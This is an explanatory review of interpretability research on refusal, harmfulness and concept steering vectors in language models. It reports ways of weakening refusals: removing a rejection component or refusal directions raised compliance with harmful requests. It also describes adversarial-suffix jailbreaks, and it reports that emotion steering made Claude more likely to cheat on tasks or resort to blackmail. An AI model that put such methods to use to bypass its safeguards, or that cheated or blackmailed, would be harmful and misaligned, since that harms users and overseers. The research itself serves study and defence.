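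Other evidence suggests that models acquire refusal late in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, contrasted harmful and harmless requests in OLMo-3 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.155, although each could be closely reproduced from half of the prompts. The model's representation of moral content, which it had learned much earlier, changed less, with a cosine of 0.757 between the versions before and after post-training. If the refusal direction mainly reflected the model's recognition of harm, we would expect it to survive post-training about as well.

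Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests to see which parts affect refusal. Swapping a single harmfulness direction changed refusals about as much as swapping a broader, three-dimensional set of moral features. So harmfulness affects refusal in this model, but about three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral features. In Llama, refusal depended on a broader range of moral content, and in Qwen the sample was too small for a clear answer. The claim that models use one general harmfulness direction when they refuse is therefore less well supported than the claim that harmfulness and refusal are different.

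Harmfulness may not have a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This would make sense if a model has to recognise fraud and explosives by different signs but can refuse both in the same way. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) likewise treats harmfulness as a subspace covering many narrower concepts. Steering along one dominant direction in that subspace nearly eliminated harmful output, with little loss of usefulness. The narrower concepts may share a large component, or the dominant direction may just be an effective way to trigger refusals. Measuring harmful output alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

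The contrast between harmful and harmless requests therefore covers at least two things, the model's recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse. Recognition of harm seems to correspond to a family of related directions, and refusal to a region of directions with much the same effect. Researchers most often take the vector at the end of the prompt, where it mostly captures the tendency to refuse.

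## Taking an "unsafe" steering vector apart

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by choosing where in the prompt to record activations. In 2026, Hiramatsu and colleagues instead broke a finished steering vector, which contrasts unsafe answers with safe ones, into parts. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few reusable directions.

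### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

Sparse autoencoders are motivated by superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. This can work if the features' directions overlap only slightly and few features are present at a time. Since nobody knows the directions in advance, the autoencoder has to learn them.

Given an activation $x$, the first half of the network, the encoder, computes an amount for each direction on its list:

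$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative and small values to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction $d_j$ by its amount $z_j$ and adds up the results:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes the sum resemble $x$ while keeping most of the amounts at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. Training doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent stands for, if anything.

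Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that an autoencoder already trained on ordinary activations gives misleading answers when it is fed a steering vector. When they fed in a corrigibility vector, the strongest latent had a value of 95. The same latent had a value of 89 when they fed in a vector of zeros. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the constant $b_{\text{enc}}$ had determined nearly the whole result. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this, because the subtraction that produces it also removes a component that all ordinary activations share and that the autoencoder's constants are set to offset.

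The other problem is that the amounts can't be negative. In the corrigibility contrast, 51% of the latents active on either side were more active on the negative side. The autoencoder gives such a latent an amount of zero, and may instead activate an unrelated latent that points the opposite way.

### Sixteen components

Hiramatsu and colleagues avoided the first problem by training a new autoencoder on differences between activations. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and answers rated for harm. They took 8,192 prompt-answer pairs with the highest severity rating and 8,192 rated safe, and recorded a model's activations at every token of the answers.

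An activation reflects the current word as well as its context, so subtracting a random safe activation from an unsafe one would mostly give the difference between two words. The researchers therefore matched each unsafe activation to the safe one with the highest cosine similarity in the same batch, then subtracted the safe one. Ideally, this cancels the word and leaves the difference in context.

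They then trained an autoencoder with only 16 latents, about four of them active for each difference. They left out the decoder's constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, so the 16 directions had to account for the whole of each difference. The amount of each direction still can't be negative, but a direction can now point towards less of something, such as less politeness.

To name a component, the researchers added it to the model's activations while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. GPT-5.4 compared these answers with unsteered ones and described what had changed. A smaller model then scored how well the description fitted the steered answers to 128 other instructions. Finally, model judges removed components that were irrelevant to the unsafe data, poorly described or redundant. They did this at two layers of two models, and 22 of the 64 components remained.

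| Model and layer | Survivors | What steering with them introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 13 | 7 | Cyberattacks; homemade explosives; human trafficking; social media; misinformation; strict legal regulation; framing the task as illegal and unethical |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 20 | 5 | Manipulative relationships; propaganda; hacking; untraceable communication; claims that the request is illegal or unethical |
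| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 6 | Evading detection; disinformation; critical infrastructure; hacking; grooming; claims that the request is illegal |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 4 | Disruption; emotional manipulation; hacking; explosives |

Most of these are kinds of harm, and a few are subjects not harmful in themselves, such as social media. Politeness and tone are missing, but this is weak evidence that the vector doesn't contain them, because the filter removed anything the judges considered irrelevant to unsafe content. If the "unsafe" vector also contains a change of tone, that change would be among the 42 discarded components.

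The researchers next tested whether each component had a consistent effect. For each of 128 instructions, a judge named the most prominent concept that steering had introduced, and the researchers measured how similar the names were. In three of the four settings, the names were more similar for the components than for the full difference-in-means vector, with average similarities of 0.42 against 0.24, 0.55 against 0.19, and 0.29 against 0.16. At layer 13 of Qwen, the full vector scored higher, 0.50 against 0.44, because it mostly introduced cyberattacks. Contrasting unsafe with safe answers at that layer therefore produces something close to a cyberattack vector.

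The components also had distinct effects. At layer 15 of Llama, the changes that two different components made to the content of answers were much less alike than the changes that one component made across different instructions. Some of this distinctness comes from the filtering, because the judges had been told to keep only components with distinct meanings. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the effects on behaviour are distinguishable, not that the directions are perpendicular.

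### Rejection inside the "unsafe" vector

The most surprising components make a model call a request illegal. The researchers asked judges to search all 16 descriptions in each setting for components that refuse, condemn or withhold. The judges found at least one in every setting, including some that the earlier filter had discarded, such as "Answer omits the requested details". So the "unsafe" vector seemed to include components that work against unsafe answers.

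They tested this by subtracting the rejection component from the vector and steering with what was left. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how much real help a model gives with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | No steering | "Unsafe" vector | "Unsafe" vector without the rejection component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
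| Qwen, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

In three of the four settings, steering with the full vector left the score at or below its normal level, which would be odd if the vector were a pure unsafety direction. Removing the rejection component clearly raised the score at the earlier layer of each model. The effect was tiny or absent at the later layers, and the small rise at layer 20 of Qwen was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

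The results at the earlier layers are better evidence of a mixture than the list of names, because the researchers used the names to make a prediction about a different behaviour and it came true. However, they rescaled the vector to its original length after removing the component, which strengthens everything else in it. If the vector had a cosine of 0.6 with the rejection component, the rest would grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=1.25$. Removing the component for explosives instead would show how much of the effect comes from this rescaling.

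It's also unclear whether "rejection" is the right name. A component that makes a model call ordinary tasks illegal could work by making those tasks seem harmful, like the *harmfulness* direction of Zhao and colleagues. This would explain why it appears in a contrast between unsafe and safe text, where we would expect to find recognition of harm. The reply inversion test could help distinguish rejection from recognition of harm.

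### Did the autoencoder find these parts or make them?

An autoencoder will produce components from any data, whether or not the model uses them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of targeted edits, they scored 0.73 and the normal ones scored 0.72.

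Hiramatsu and colleagues used one of the three types that failed, but for a quite different task. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many latents as dimensions, whereas Hiramatsu and colleagues used 16 latents, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in Qwen or Llama. An autoencoder this small is less likely to contain spurious features and more likely to merge real ones.

Another known problem is feature splitting, where one latent breaks up into several narrower ones as the autoencoder gets larger. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, splits into three. The "unsafe" components split as well. Autoencoders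 with 16, 32, 64 and 128 latents left 7, 8, 18 and 33 surviving components at layer 13 of Qwen. With 64 latents, there were separate components for malware, hacking techniques, software vulnerabilities and denial-of-service attacks. The number seven therefore depends on the size of the autoencoder, and we shouldn't read it as the number of concepts in the vector.

Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether the model has a *general* concept of harm. If every kind of harm shared a direction, the autoencoder could put part of that direction into each specialised component, leaving no general component on the list. This is less of a worry for the rejection component, which isn't a kind of unsafe content.

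Hiramatsu and colleagues ran several controls:

- They trained the autoencoder again from a different random start. The numbers of survivors changed from 7, 5, 6 and 4 to 5, 8, 6 and 5, but the same broad subjects returned, including hacking, explosives, misinformation and rejection.
- They replaced the 16 components with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter. Only 5 survived across the four settings, compared with 22 from the autoencoder, so the filter alone can't account for the result.
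- They passed the full "unsafe" vector, and a similar vector for medical text, through the autoencoders. The outputs had an average cosine of 0.96 with the originals, so the components do account for nearly all of what they are meant to explain.
- They replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the main perpendicular axes in a dataset. The surviving components were about as consistent, but they had different meanings and were less closely related to harm. At layer 23 of Llama, the only survivor made the model use the word "online".

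The first two controls are reassuring. The third is weaker than it looks, because a vector close to the average of the training differences should be easy to rebuild from almost any good summary of them. The last control is evidence against treating the components as the only correct way to divide the vector, since another reasonable method divides the same differences differently. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't unique.

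The names need separate scrutiny, because language models supplied and scored them with no human labels to check against. Joad and colleagues found that such names can depend heavily on the examples shown to the judge. When they showed GPT-4 the prompts that most activated one latent in a mixed dataset, it described the latent as requests that refer to missing or external content. With prompts from a dataset about crime, it labelled the same latent "Malware and doxxing requests". Testing a description on new instructions, as Hiramatsu and colleagues did, catches descriptions that fit only the first ten instructions, but not a bias that the judges share. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the network may not use a feature, even a well-described one.

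### A shared core and a long tail

If an "unsafe" vector has many parts, a refusal vector might have them too. Joad and colleagues, whose 11 refusal directions all had much the same effect when used for steering, looked for these parts with existing autoencoders for Gemma 2. They applied the autoencoders to ordinary activations just before the model's answer, which avoids the problems that Mayne and colleagues had identified. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active for refused requests than for benign requests that the model accepted, and kept the top 1,000.

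They report that roughly 880 latents appear on all 11 lists at each of the three layers they examined. This is inconsistent with their own counts for pairs of lists. At layer 20, for example, two of the lists share only 767 latents, so at most 767 can be on all 11. The overlap between pairs is still large, but the shared pool of benign requests could account for some of it, and latents near the bottom of such long lists may have little to do with refusal.

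Steering gives more direct evidence of a common core. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the directions of only the ten highest-ranked latents and added the result to the model's activations. In Gemma, all 11 of these averaged directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign. Random latents had much weaker effects.

The rest of each list includes latents specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. Some respond to requests for harassment, and others to requests to draw a picture or transcribe a recording. These latents might explain the different styles of refusal. The styles were quite consistent in Gemma, where all the refusals produced with the "human" direction cited the model's nature or limitations, and 76% of those produced with the direction from unfinished questions called the request unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the "human"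 direction most often led to refusals about safety.

Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Removing ten of the 11 directions, one at a time, prevented Gemma's refusals on at most 4% of a varied set of requests, and removing the other prevented them on 14%. Removing directions built from a mixture of all 11 kinds prevented refusals on 46% or 79% of requests on average, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. Mixing isn't necessary for a large effect, though, since removing a direction built from another set of purely safety-related requests prevented refusals on 76%.

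### Different vectors, the same circuits

The 11 directions came from different requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) instead made three vectors for refusal, each by a different method. They computed one by difference in means and trained the other two, one to make desired answers more likely and the other to favour desired answers over undesired ones. All three steered well, although the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

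They then traced how each vector produced its effect. A model's layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately. The researchers estimated how much each connection between these parts contributed to the change in the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the effect. About 10% of the connections were enough.

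Cheng and colleagues compared all three vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and found that the circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect. Part of this agreement may come from the training data. They steered the model with the difference-in-means vector to get examples of it complying with harmful requests, so the other two vectors were trained partly on that vector's output. They also added all three vectors at the same layer and tested only refusal.

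The researchers also set the least important entries of each vector to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their entries zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In one extreme case, a Llama vector with 9 of its 3,072 entries left lost about 5% of its effect on one benchmark. The three vectors shared more of their important entries than chance would predict.

A vector with nine entries could contain more than nine concepts, because each entry is a coordinate, and a single coordinate usually contributes to many features. Cheng and colleagues found signs of several concepts when they examined what individual attention heads pass on from the vector. In Gemma, one head favoured words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition", while another favoured "integrity" and "honesty". The researchers selected these words from each head's top 20, so they are suggestive rather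 than conclusive.

### How many parts can have one effect

A small example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose there is one core direction $c$ that later layers use to decide whether to refuse. Each of 11 kinds of refusal also has its own style direction $t_i$, and all 12 directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector for each kind is

$$v_i=0.6\,c+0.8\,t_i.$$

Any two of these vectors have a cosine of $0.6^2=0.36$, so they look like quite different directions. But adding one unit of any of them moves the activation 0.6 units along the core, so all 11 increase refusals equally. They also act through the same circuit, because it responds to $c$. Only the style of the refusal depends on the vector.

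If an activation contains one unit of the core and no style, removing its component along $v_i$ takes away only $0.6^2=36\%$ of the core, which may not be enough to stop a refusal. Averaging all 11 vectors mostly cancels the styles, so their average has a cosine of 0.93 with the core.

| Vector, scaled to length 1 | Movement along the core when added | Share of the core lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
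| One kind of refusal | 0.60 | 36% |
| Average of all 11 kinds | 0.93 | 86% |

With these invented numbers, the 11 directions share one control over the refusal rate but produce 11 styles of wording. Refusal in real models is probably more complicated, since Wollschläger and colleagues found evidence of more than one mechanism. One could test this account by subtracting the average of the 11 real directions from each of them and steering with the remainders. If the account is right, the remainders should change how a refusal sounds without making refusals more common.

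## A thousand concepts and their opposites, extracted from matched stories

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject as well as in harm, and most of the vectors described so far reflect differences of that kind. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (October 2026) tried to control for them on a large scale. They had language models write pairs of stories with the same characters in the same situation, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They then computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of concepts from about two million such stories. The vectors are highly reproducible, respond to text quite unlike the stories, and steer models from three families. This is the strongest case so far that a contrast can yield a coherent direction, but it is less clear whether that direction represents the concept it is named after.

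### Emotion vectors came first

The use of stories comes from Anthropic, where Sofroniew and colleagues published "emotion vectors" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes them in detail. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They then found the main axes along which activations varied on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those axes from every vector. Steering with the resulting vectors changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail.

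Hollowell used newly written stories to repeat the extraction on the base Gemma 2 27B model, which has had no assistant training, but did not repeat the steering. The axis along which the 171 vectors varied most accounted for 26.7% of their variation, compared with about 27% in Claude. It correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis matched ratings of arousal (how agitated or subdued an emotion is), but only in late layers and only with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

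van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a likely reason why arousal is harder to recover. They extracted vectors from two smaller models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and gave each model stories written by both. Pleasantness came through whoever the author was. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with those by Apertus. Both models showed the same pattern, so the difference must come from the stories.

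### Calm compared with what?

Scherbakov and colleagues object to how the emotion vectors define an opposite. Subtracting the average of all emotions in effect contrasts each emotion with the other 170. Most of those are unpleasant, so a vector for calm would mostly point from unpleasant to pleasant, and editing the list of emotions would change it.

An invented example shows how much the opposite matters. Each emotion has a score from -1 to 1 for pleasantness and another for arousal. Calm is pleasant and subdued, so it sits at $(1,-1)$, while the other emotions average $(-0.5, 0)$.

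| Calm minus | Change in pleasantness | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious $(-1, 1)$ | 2 | -2 |
| Bored $(-1,-1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| Excited $(1, 1)$ | 0 | -2 |
| Average of the other emotions | 1.5 | -1 |

One could reasonably label all four rows "calm", yet the vectors for calm minus bored and calm minus excited are perpendicular. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore argue that the pair of concepts defines the direction, rather than one concept alone.

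A text can also be compared with a neutral one instead of its opposite. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, point out that "This film is wonderful" can be set against "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". The neutral comparison contrasts having an opinion with having none, rather than contrasting two opinions. They fitted filters that retain several directions at once, and found that those fitted to opposites strengthened both sides of a concept more consistently than those fitted to presence and absence.

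They also tested whether a contrast carries over to new subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, they fitted 20 directions to tweets for and against four political topics. These directions contained only 52% of the squared length of the for-and-against contrast on a fifth topic. For positive and negative reviews, with one kind of review left out, the figure was 76%. With only about 200 tweets per topic, noise accounts for some of the shortfall, but the "for versus against" direction probably also varies somewhat with the subject.

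Wang and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much the choice of opposite matters. They steered models towards single words. For example, they built a vector to push a model from "treasury" to "bank" by contrasting two lists of clues. Both lists included "money" and "finance", but one added "teller" and the other "bonds". They built more vectors for "bank" the same way, starting from "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". The cosines between vectors for the same target were only about 0.3 to 0.4. Without noise, we would expect about 0.5 if the target and starting words were all equally far apart.

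### Two million stories for $500

Each pair in the new study starts from a one- or two-sentence description of the contrast. In the description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", one agent works honestly towards the intended goal while another exploits the reward system for credit. The 1,036 pairs fall into 148 classes chosen for their relevance to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, attitudes to shutdown, and habits of reasoning.

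For each pair, a language model first writes a setup with a protagonist and some shared constraints, then uses it to write two stories of 200 to 400 words, one for each side. Scherbakov and colleagues used ten setups in each of five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, including diaries, fables and memos. Two models generated stories, which gives $10\times5\times10\times2=1{,}000$ stories per side. The whole collection cost about $500.

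They passed the stories through six models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They averaged each story's activations over all tokens after the first 50, then computed the difference-in-means vector for each pair. Anything both stories take from the setup, including the topic and the cast, should cancel. This is an advantage over the emotion vectors, which came from stories written independently for each emotion.

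The prompt around a story has little effect on the vector. In Qwen, presenting the same stories in five formats, such as plain text or an assistant's reply, produced vectors with average cosine similarities of at least 0.918 to one another. The vectors that changed most across formats were for concepts about how an answer is produced, such as verbosity versus terseness.

### When a good classifier is a poor direction

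Scherbakov and colleagues tested each vector by scoring held-out stories on how far they lay along it. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen story from the concept's side scores higher than one from the opposite side, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also built pairs of vectors from separate sets of stories and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. The ranges below cover the medians for three models.

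| Stories per side | AUROC | Cosine between two separate vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, kept in matched pairs | not given | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, kept in matched pairs | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector built from eight stories per side already sorts new stories quite well, but repeating the experiment with eight other stories gives a vector about 65 degrees away. Both can sort well because many different directions in activation space put most stories on the correct side. An AUROC of 0.9 is therefore not enough to show that the method identifies a single direction for the concept.

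The table also shows what matching is worth. If each vector is a fixed signal plus independent noise, and one story per side has $k$ times as much squared noise as squared signal, then two vectors built from $n$ stories per side should have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1+k/n}.$$

In the first two rows, the researchers drew the two sides separately, and $k\approx10.6$ fits both rows. In the last two, they kept each story with its partner, and $k\approx2.8$ fits both. Keeping the pairs together therefore reduces noise about as much as collecting nearly four times as many stories.

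Agreement of 0.995 between the two halves of the collection means almost no noise is left. It doesn't rule out confounds, because both halves come from the same generators following the same instructions. As a harder test, the researchers left out a whole language, genre or generator, then built one vector from the omitted group and another from everything else.

| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine between the two vectors |
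|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

Sorting is nearly perfect in every case, so what the vectors capture isn't specific to English or fables. But by the formula above, noise alone would lower these cosines only to about 0.99, so the rest of the gap must come from the stories. Two models given the same descriptions wrote stories that produced vectors 30 degrees apart. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and the two unshared parts are the same size, then about 13% of each vector's squared length depends on which model wrote the stories.

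Language has a smaller effect. The contrast in Mandarin stories differs from the contrast in the other four languages by a vector 9 to 12% as long as the overall contrast, and this difference is partly shared across concepts.

### Does the label fit real text?

Scherbakov and colleagues next searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the strongest responses, and a language model judged whether the words that triggered the response clearly expressed that side. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and about 99% of pairs had 16 or more, even though the vectors were made entirely from synthetic stories.

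Their precision was lower. Across the searches, 49 to 54% of the selected texts contained a confirmed example, even though these were the top 0.1% by score. Some concepts, such as memory errors in code, are rare in ordinary text, which lowers the figure. But the judge was given the concept to look for and didn't have to decide whether another of the 1,036 pairs fitted better, which may have raised it.

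The steering test doesn't measure selectivity either. For each of 1,035 pairs, the models answered 24 neutral prompts while the researchers added or subtracted the vector. A judge scored the answers for expressing the target concept, staying on topic and being fluent, but didn't score them for any other concept. The three scores were combined into one from 0 to 2, which averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at the best settings. The vectors clearly change behaviour as intended in both directions, which few contrasts in the earlier experiments did so broadly. At the highest strength, however, 47% of Qwen's answers steered towards the opposite side were repetitive, compared with 2% of Gemma's.

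Some of the published examples suggest that the directions don't isolate their concepts perfectly. When a user asks Llama to explain a note about a new office policy, it normally asks to see the note. Steered towards terseness, it replies "I can't help with that," which is short but also a refusal. Asked whether eating vegetables is enjoyable, Qwen calls vegetables just a biological necessity when steered towards directness and delightful when steered towards indirectness. A change of opinion isn't part of being more or less direct, though these are single examples.

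### Neighbours of warmth

If a vector contains more than its label, we would expect vectors with different labels to overlap. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has these cosines with others:

| Other pair | Cosine with warmth versus coldness |
|---|---|
| Empathy versus indifference | 0.943 |
| Emotional availability versus withdrawal | 0.887 |
| Care versus harm | 0.850 |
| Median of the other 1,035 pairs | 0.163 |

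These concepts are related, so we would expect some overlap between their vectors. It is unclear whether warmth and empathy have separate directions or whether their two vectors are noisy copies of a single direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues estimated the noise by splitting each pair's stories in half, building a vector from each half, and measuring how much the two vectors disagreed. They compared this noise with the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour, measured between different halves so that shared noise couldn't make two concepts look more alike. In all three models, every concept was more than 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise would explain. The vectors for warmth and empathy are therefore measurably different.

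This is a weak standard for calling them different *concepts*, though. More stories reduce the noise, so with enough of them, any two sets that differ systematically will pass the test. The vectors for warmth and empathy are 19 degrees apart. Vectors for the same pair are typically 30 degrees apart when the stories come from different generators, so they would also count as distinct by this test. Scherbakov and colleagues are suitably cautious about individual readings, and note that a strong response may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

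Much of the overlap comes from a few components shared across the collection. In Qwen, six components account for 64% of the vectors' total squared length, after each vector is scaled to length 1. The largest accounts for 24% and seems to separate good from bad. Its counterpart in Llama has a cosine of 0.90 with the vector for earning versus breaking trust and 0.87 with the vector for collaboration versus sabotage. About four-fifths of the trust vector's squared length (0.90² = 0.81) therefore lies along a component that it shares with many other virtues.

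As an outside check, the researchers subtracted average activations for one-star product reviews from those for five-star reviews. The resulting direction ordered reviews by rating. Its cosine with the average of all the concept vectors, which is closely aligned with the largest component, was only about 0.3. So "good versus bad" in the stories is related to liking a product but far from identical to it.

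A trust vector that also contains goodness doesn't help anyone who wants to change trust alone, though it may be right to include goodness, since being trustworthy is a way of being good. The choice of opposites makes the problem worse, because most of the pairs set a virtue against a vice. Contrasting honesty with tact instead of deception would put something good on both sides and should remove much of the shared component, but the result would be a vector for honesty versus tact.

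### How much is vocabulary?

Matched stories share a plot but differ in wording. In English, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. To test how well words alone separate the stories, Scherbakov and colleagues built a similar classifier from word frequencies, without a language model. Its median AUROC was 0.986, and removing common words such as "the" hardly changed that. Near-perfect sorting of held-out stories therefore doesn't show that a vector captures anything beyond vocabulary.

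To test whether the vectors depended on a few distinctive words, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "place" and "matter", and computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a "utilitarian push". The vectors evidently don't depend on just a handful of words, but masking 60 words leaves thousands of others, so vocabulary as a whole could still contribute a good deal.

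Other evidence suggests that the vectors do reflect context. In the middle layers of Qwen, a token's position along a vector depended more on the preceding words than on the current one. Hollowell found something similar for emotions in Gemma. When a document contained the word for a vector's emotion, the vector responded most strongly to that word only 6.1% of the time. But in the same model, the raw word vectors for emotions were already arranged partly by pleasantness before any layer had processed them, with a correlation of 0.48. The model seems to build on associations present in its word vectors.

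Pairs whose two sides use similar words are the hardest cases, and they include some of the most important for AI safety. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and pursuing the intended goal versus a substitute were among the slowest 5% of pairs to reach a stable direction. A vector for such a pair needs more stories, but if it works, vocabulary is less likely to explain why.

The pattern of cosines among the 1,036 vectors is almost the same in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with a median rank correlation of 0.987 for each concept's list of similarities. This agreement is less informative than it looks because all three models processed the same stories, so any confound in the stories would appear in all three.

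### Pushing back against jailbreaks

The most demanding causal test used an attack that adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. An algorithm chooses the tokens to make the model comply. Scherbakov and colleagues found the five vectors that the string shifted most and steered towards their safe sides at the last token of the prompt. As a control, they steered along three random directions. The table gives average harmfulness on a 0-to-1 scale for 520 requests, at the strongest setting.

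| Steering | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.340 |
| Towards the safe side | 0.079 | 0.201 |
| Towards the unsafe side | 0.549 | 0.363 |
| Along random directions | 0.377 | 0.332 |
| Along the same random directions, reversed | 0.400 | 0.263 |

In Qwen, random directions produced a third of the drop that the safety vectors did. The attack strings are tuned to one state of the model, so any large change to that state may stop some of them from working. Random directions don't account for the other two-thirds of the drop, and reversing the safety vectors made answers no safer, which is good evidence that the vectors' direction matters.

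In Llama, steering with three random directions reduced harmfulness by 0.008, compared with 0.139 for the safety vectors. Reversing the same three directions reduced it by 0.077, more than half as much as the safety vectors did. A random direction has no correct sign, so the reversed version is an equally valid control. With only three random directions, the control is too noisy to show how much of Llama's improvement is specific to the safety vectors. The attack rarely worked on Gemma even without steering, and steering changed its score only from 0.101 to 0.091.

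It is also hard to tell which concept caused the effect. The vectors with the largest shifts in Qwen include refusing to help with biological weapons and rejecting harmful requests written in cipher. Their opposites are helping and complying, so each contrast includes refusal in general. Steering caused a refusal rate of at most 0.6% on 100 ordinary requests, whereas adding the usual refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. This may mean that the new vectors are more selective, or only that the researchers applied them at a single token.

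Llama's list is odder. Two of the ten largest shifts were from "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and from "guilt" to "innocence". The gibberish string used in the attack has no obvious connection with accessible buildings or products. These vectors probably responded because they share some component with other vectors, and their names are a poor guide to what the attack changed.

### Building better contrasts automatically

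Because the pair determines the direction, a pair that also differs in an unintended feature can distort it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) steer image generators by adding a vector to the encoded text of a prompt. When the examples for age contrast "young woman" with "old man", increasing the age also turns women into men. The vector also encodes gender, as the arithmetic for unbalanced features predicts.

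To fix this, they instruct a language model to write balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and average activations only over the words that carry the concept, here "young" and "old". The edited faces then keep their gender much better. The method removes the association that the examples introduced, but it can't remove one that the encoder itself attaches to the word "old".

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in only one word. A language model supplies 100 subjects per concept, and each fills a template such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences match in length, topic and grammar, but because the contrast depends on one word, the vector may represent the word "happy" more than the concept of happiness. Long stories show a concept in many forms, but they differ in other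 ways too. The paper also builds pairs of images that show the same scene with only the concept changed, which avoids wording altogether.

Wang and colleagues automate the checking as well as the writing. GPT-4o produces 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters then discard lists that give away the answer, fail a second check by GPT-4o, don't produce distinguishable activations, or nearly duplicate another list. About a quarter pass all four filters.

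Wang and colleagues tried the same method on refusal, contrasting it with complying, explaining and role-playing, and averaging the three resulting vectors. A judge scored how strongly Llama refused requests, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the new vector, Llama scored 1.66 on harmful requests and 0.28 on harmless ones, compared with 1.36 and 0.58 under contrastive activation addition, which uses multiple-choice pairs. The new vector thus produced stronger refusals of harmful requests and weaker refusals of harmless ones, although the researchers call these results preliminary. Using several opposites may help because averaging partly removes what is peculiar to each.

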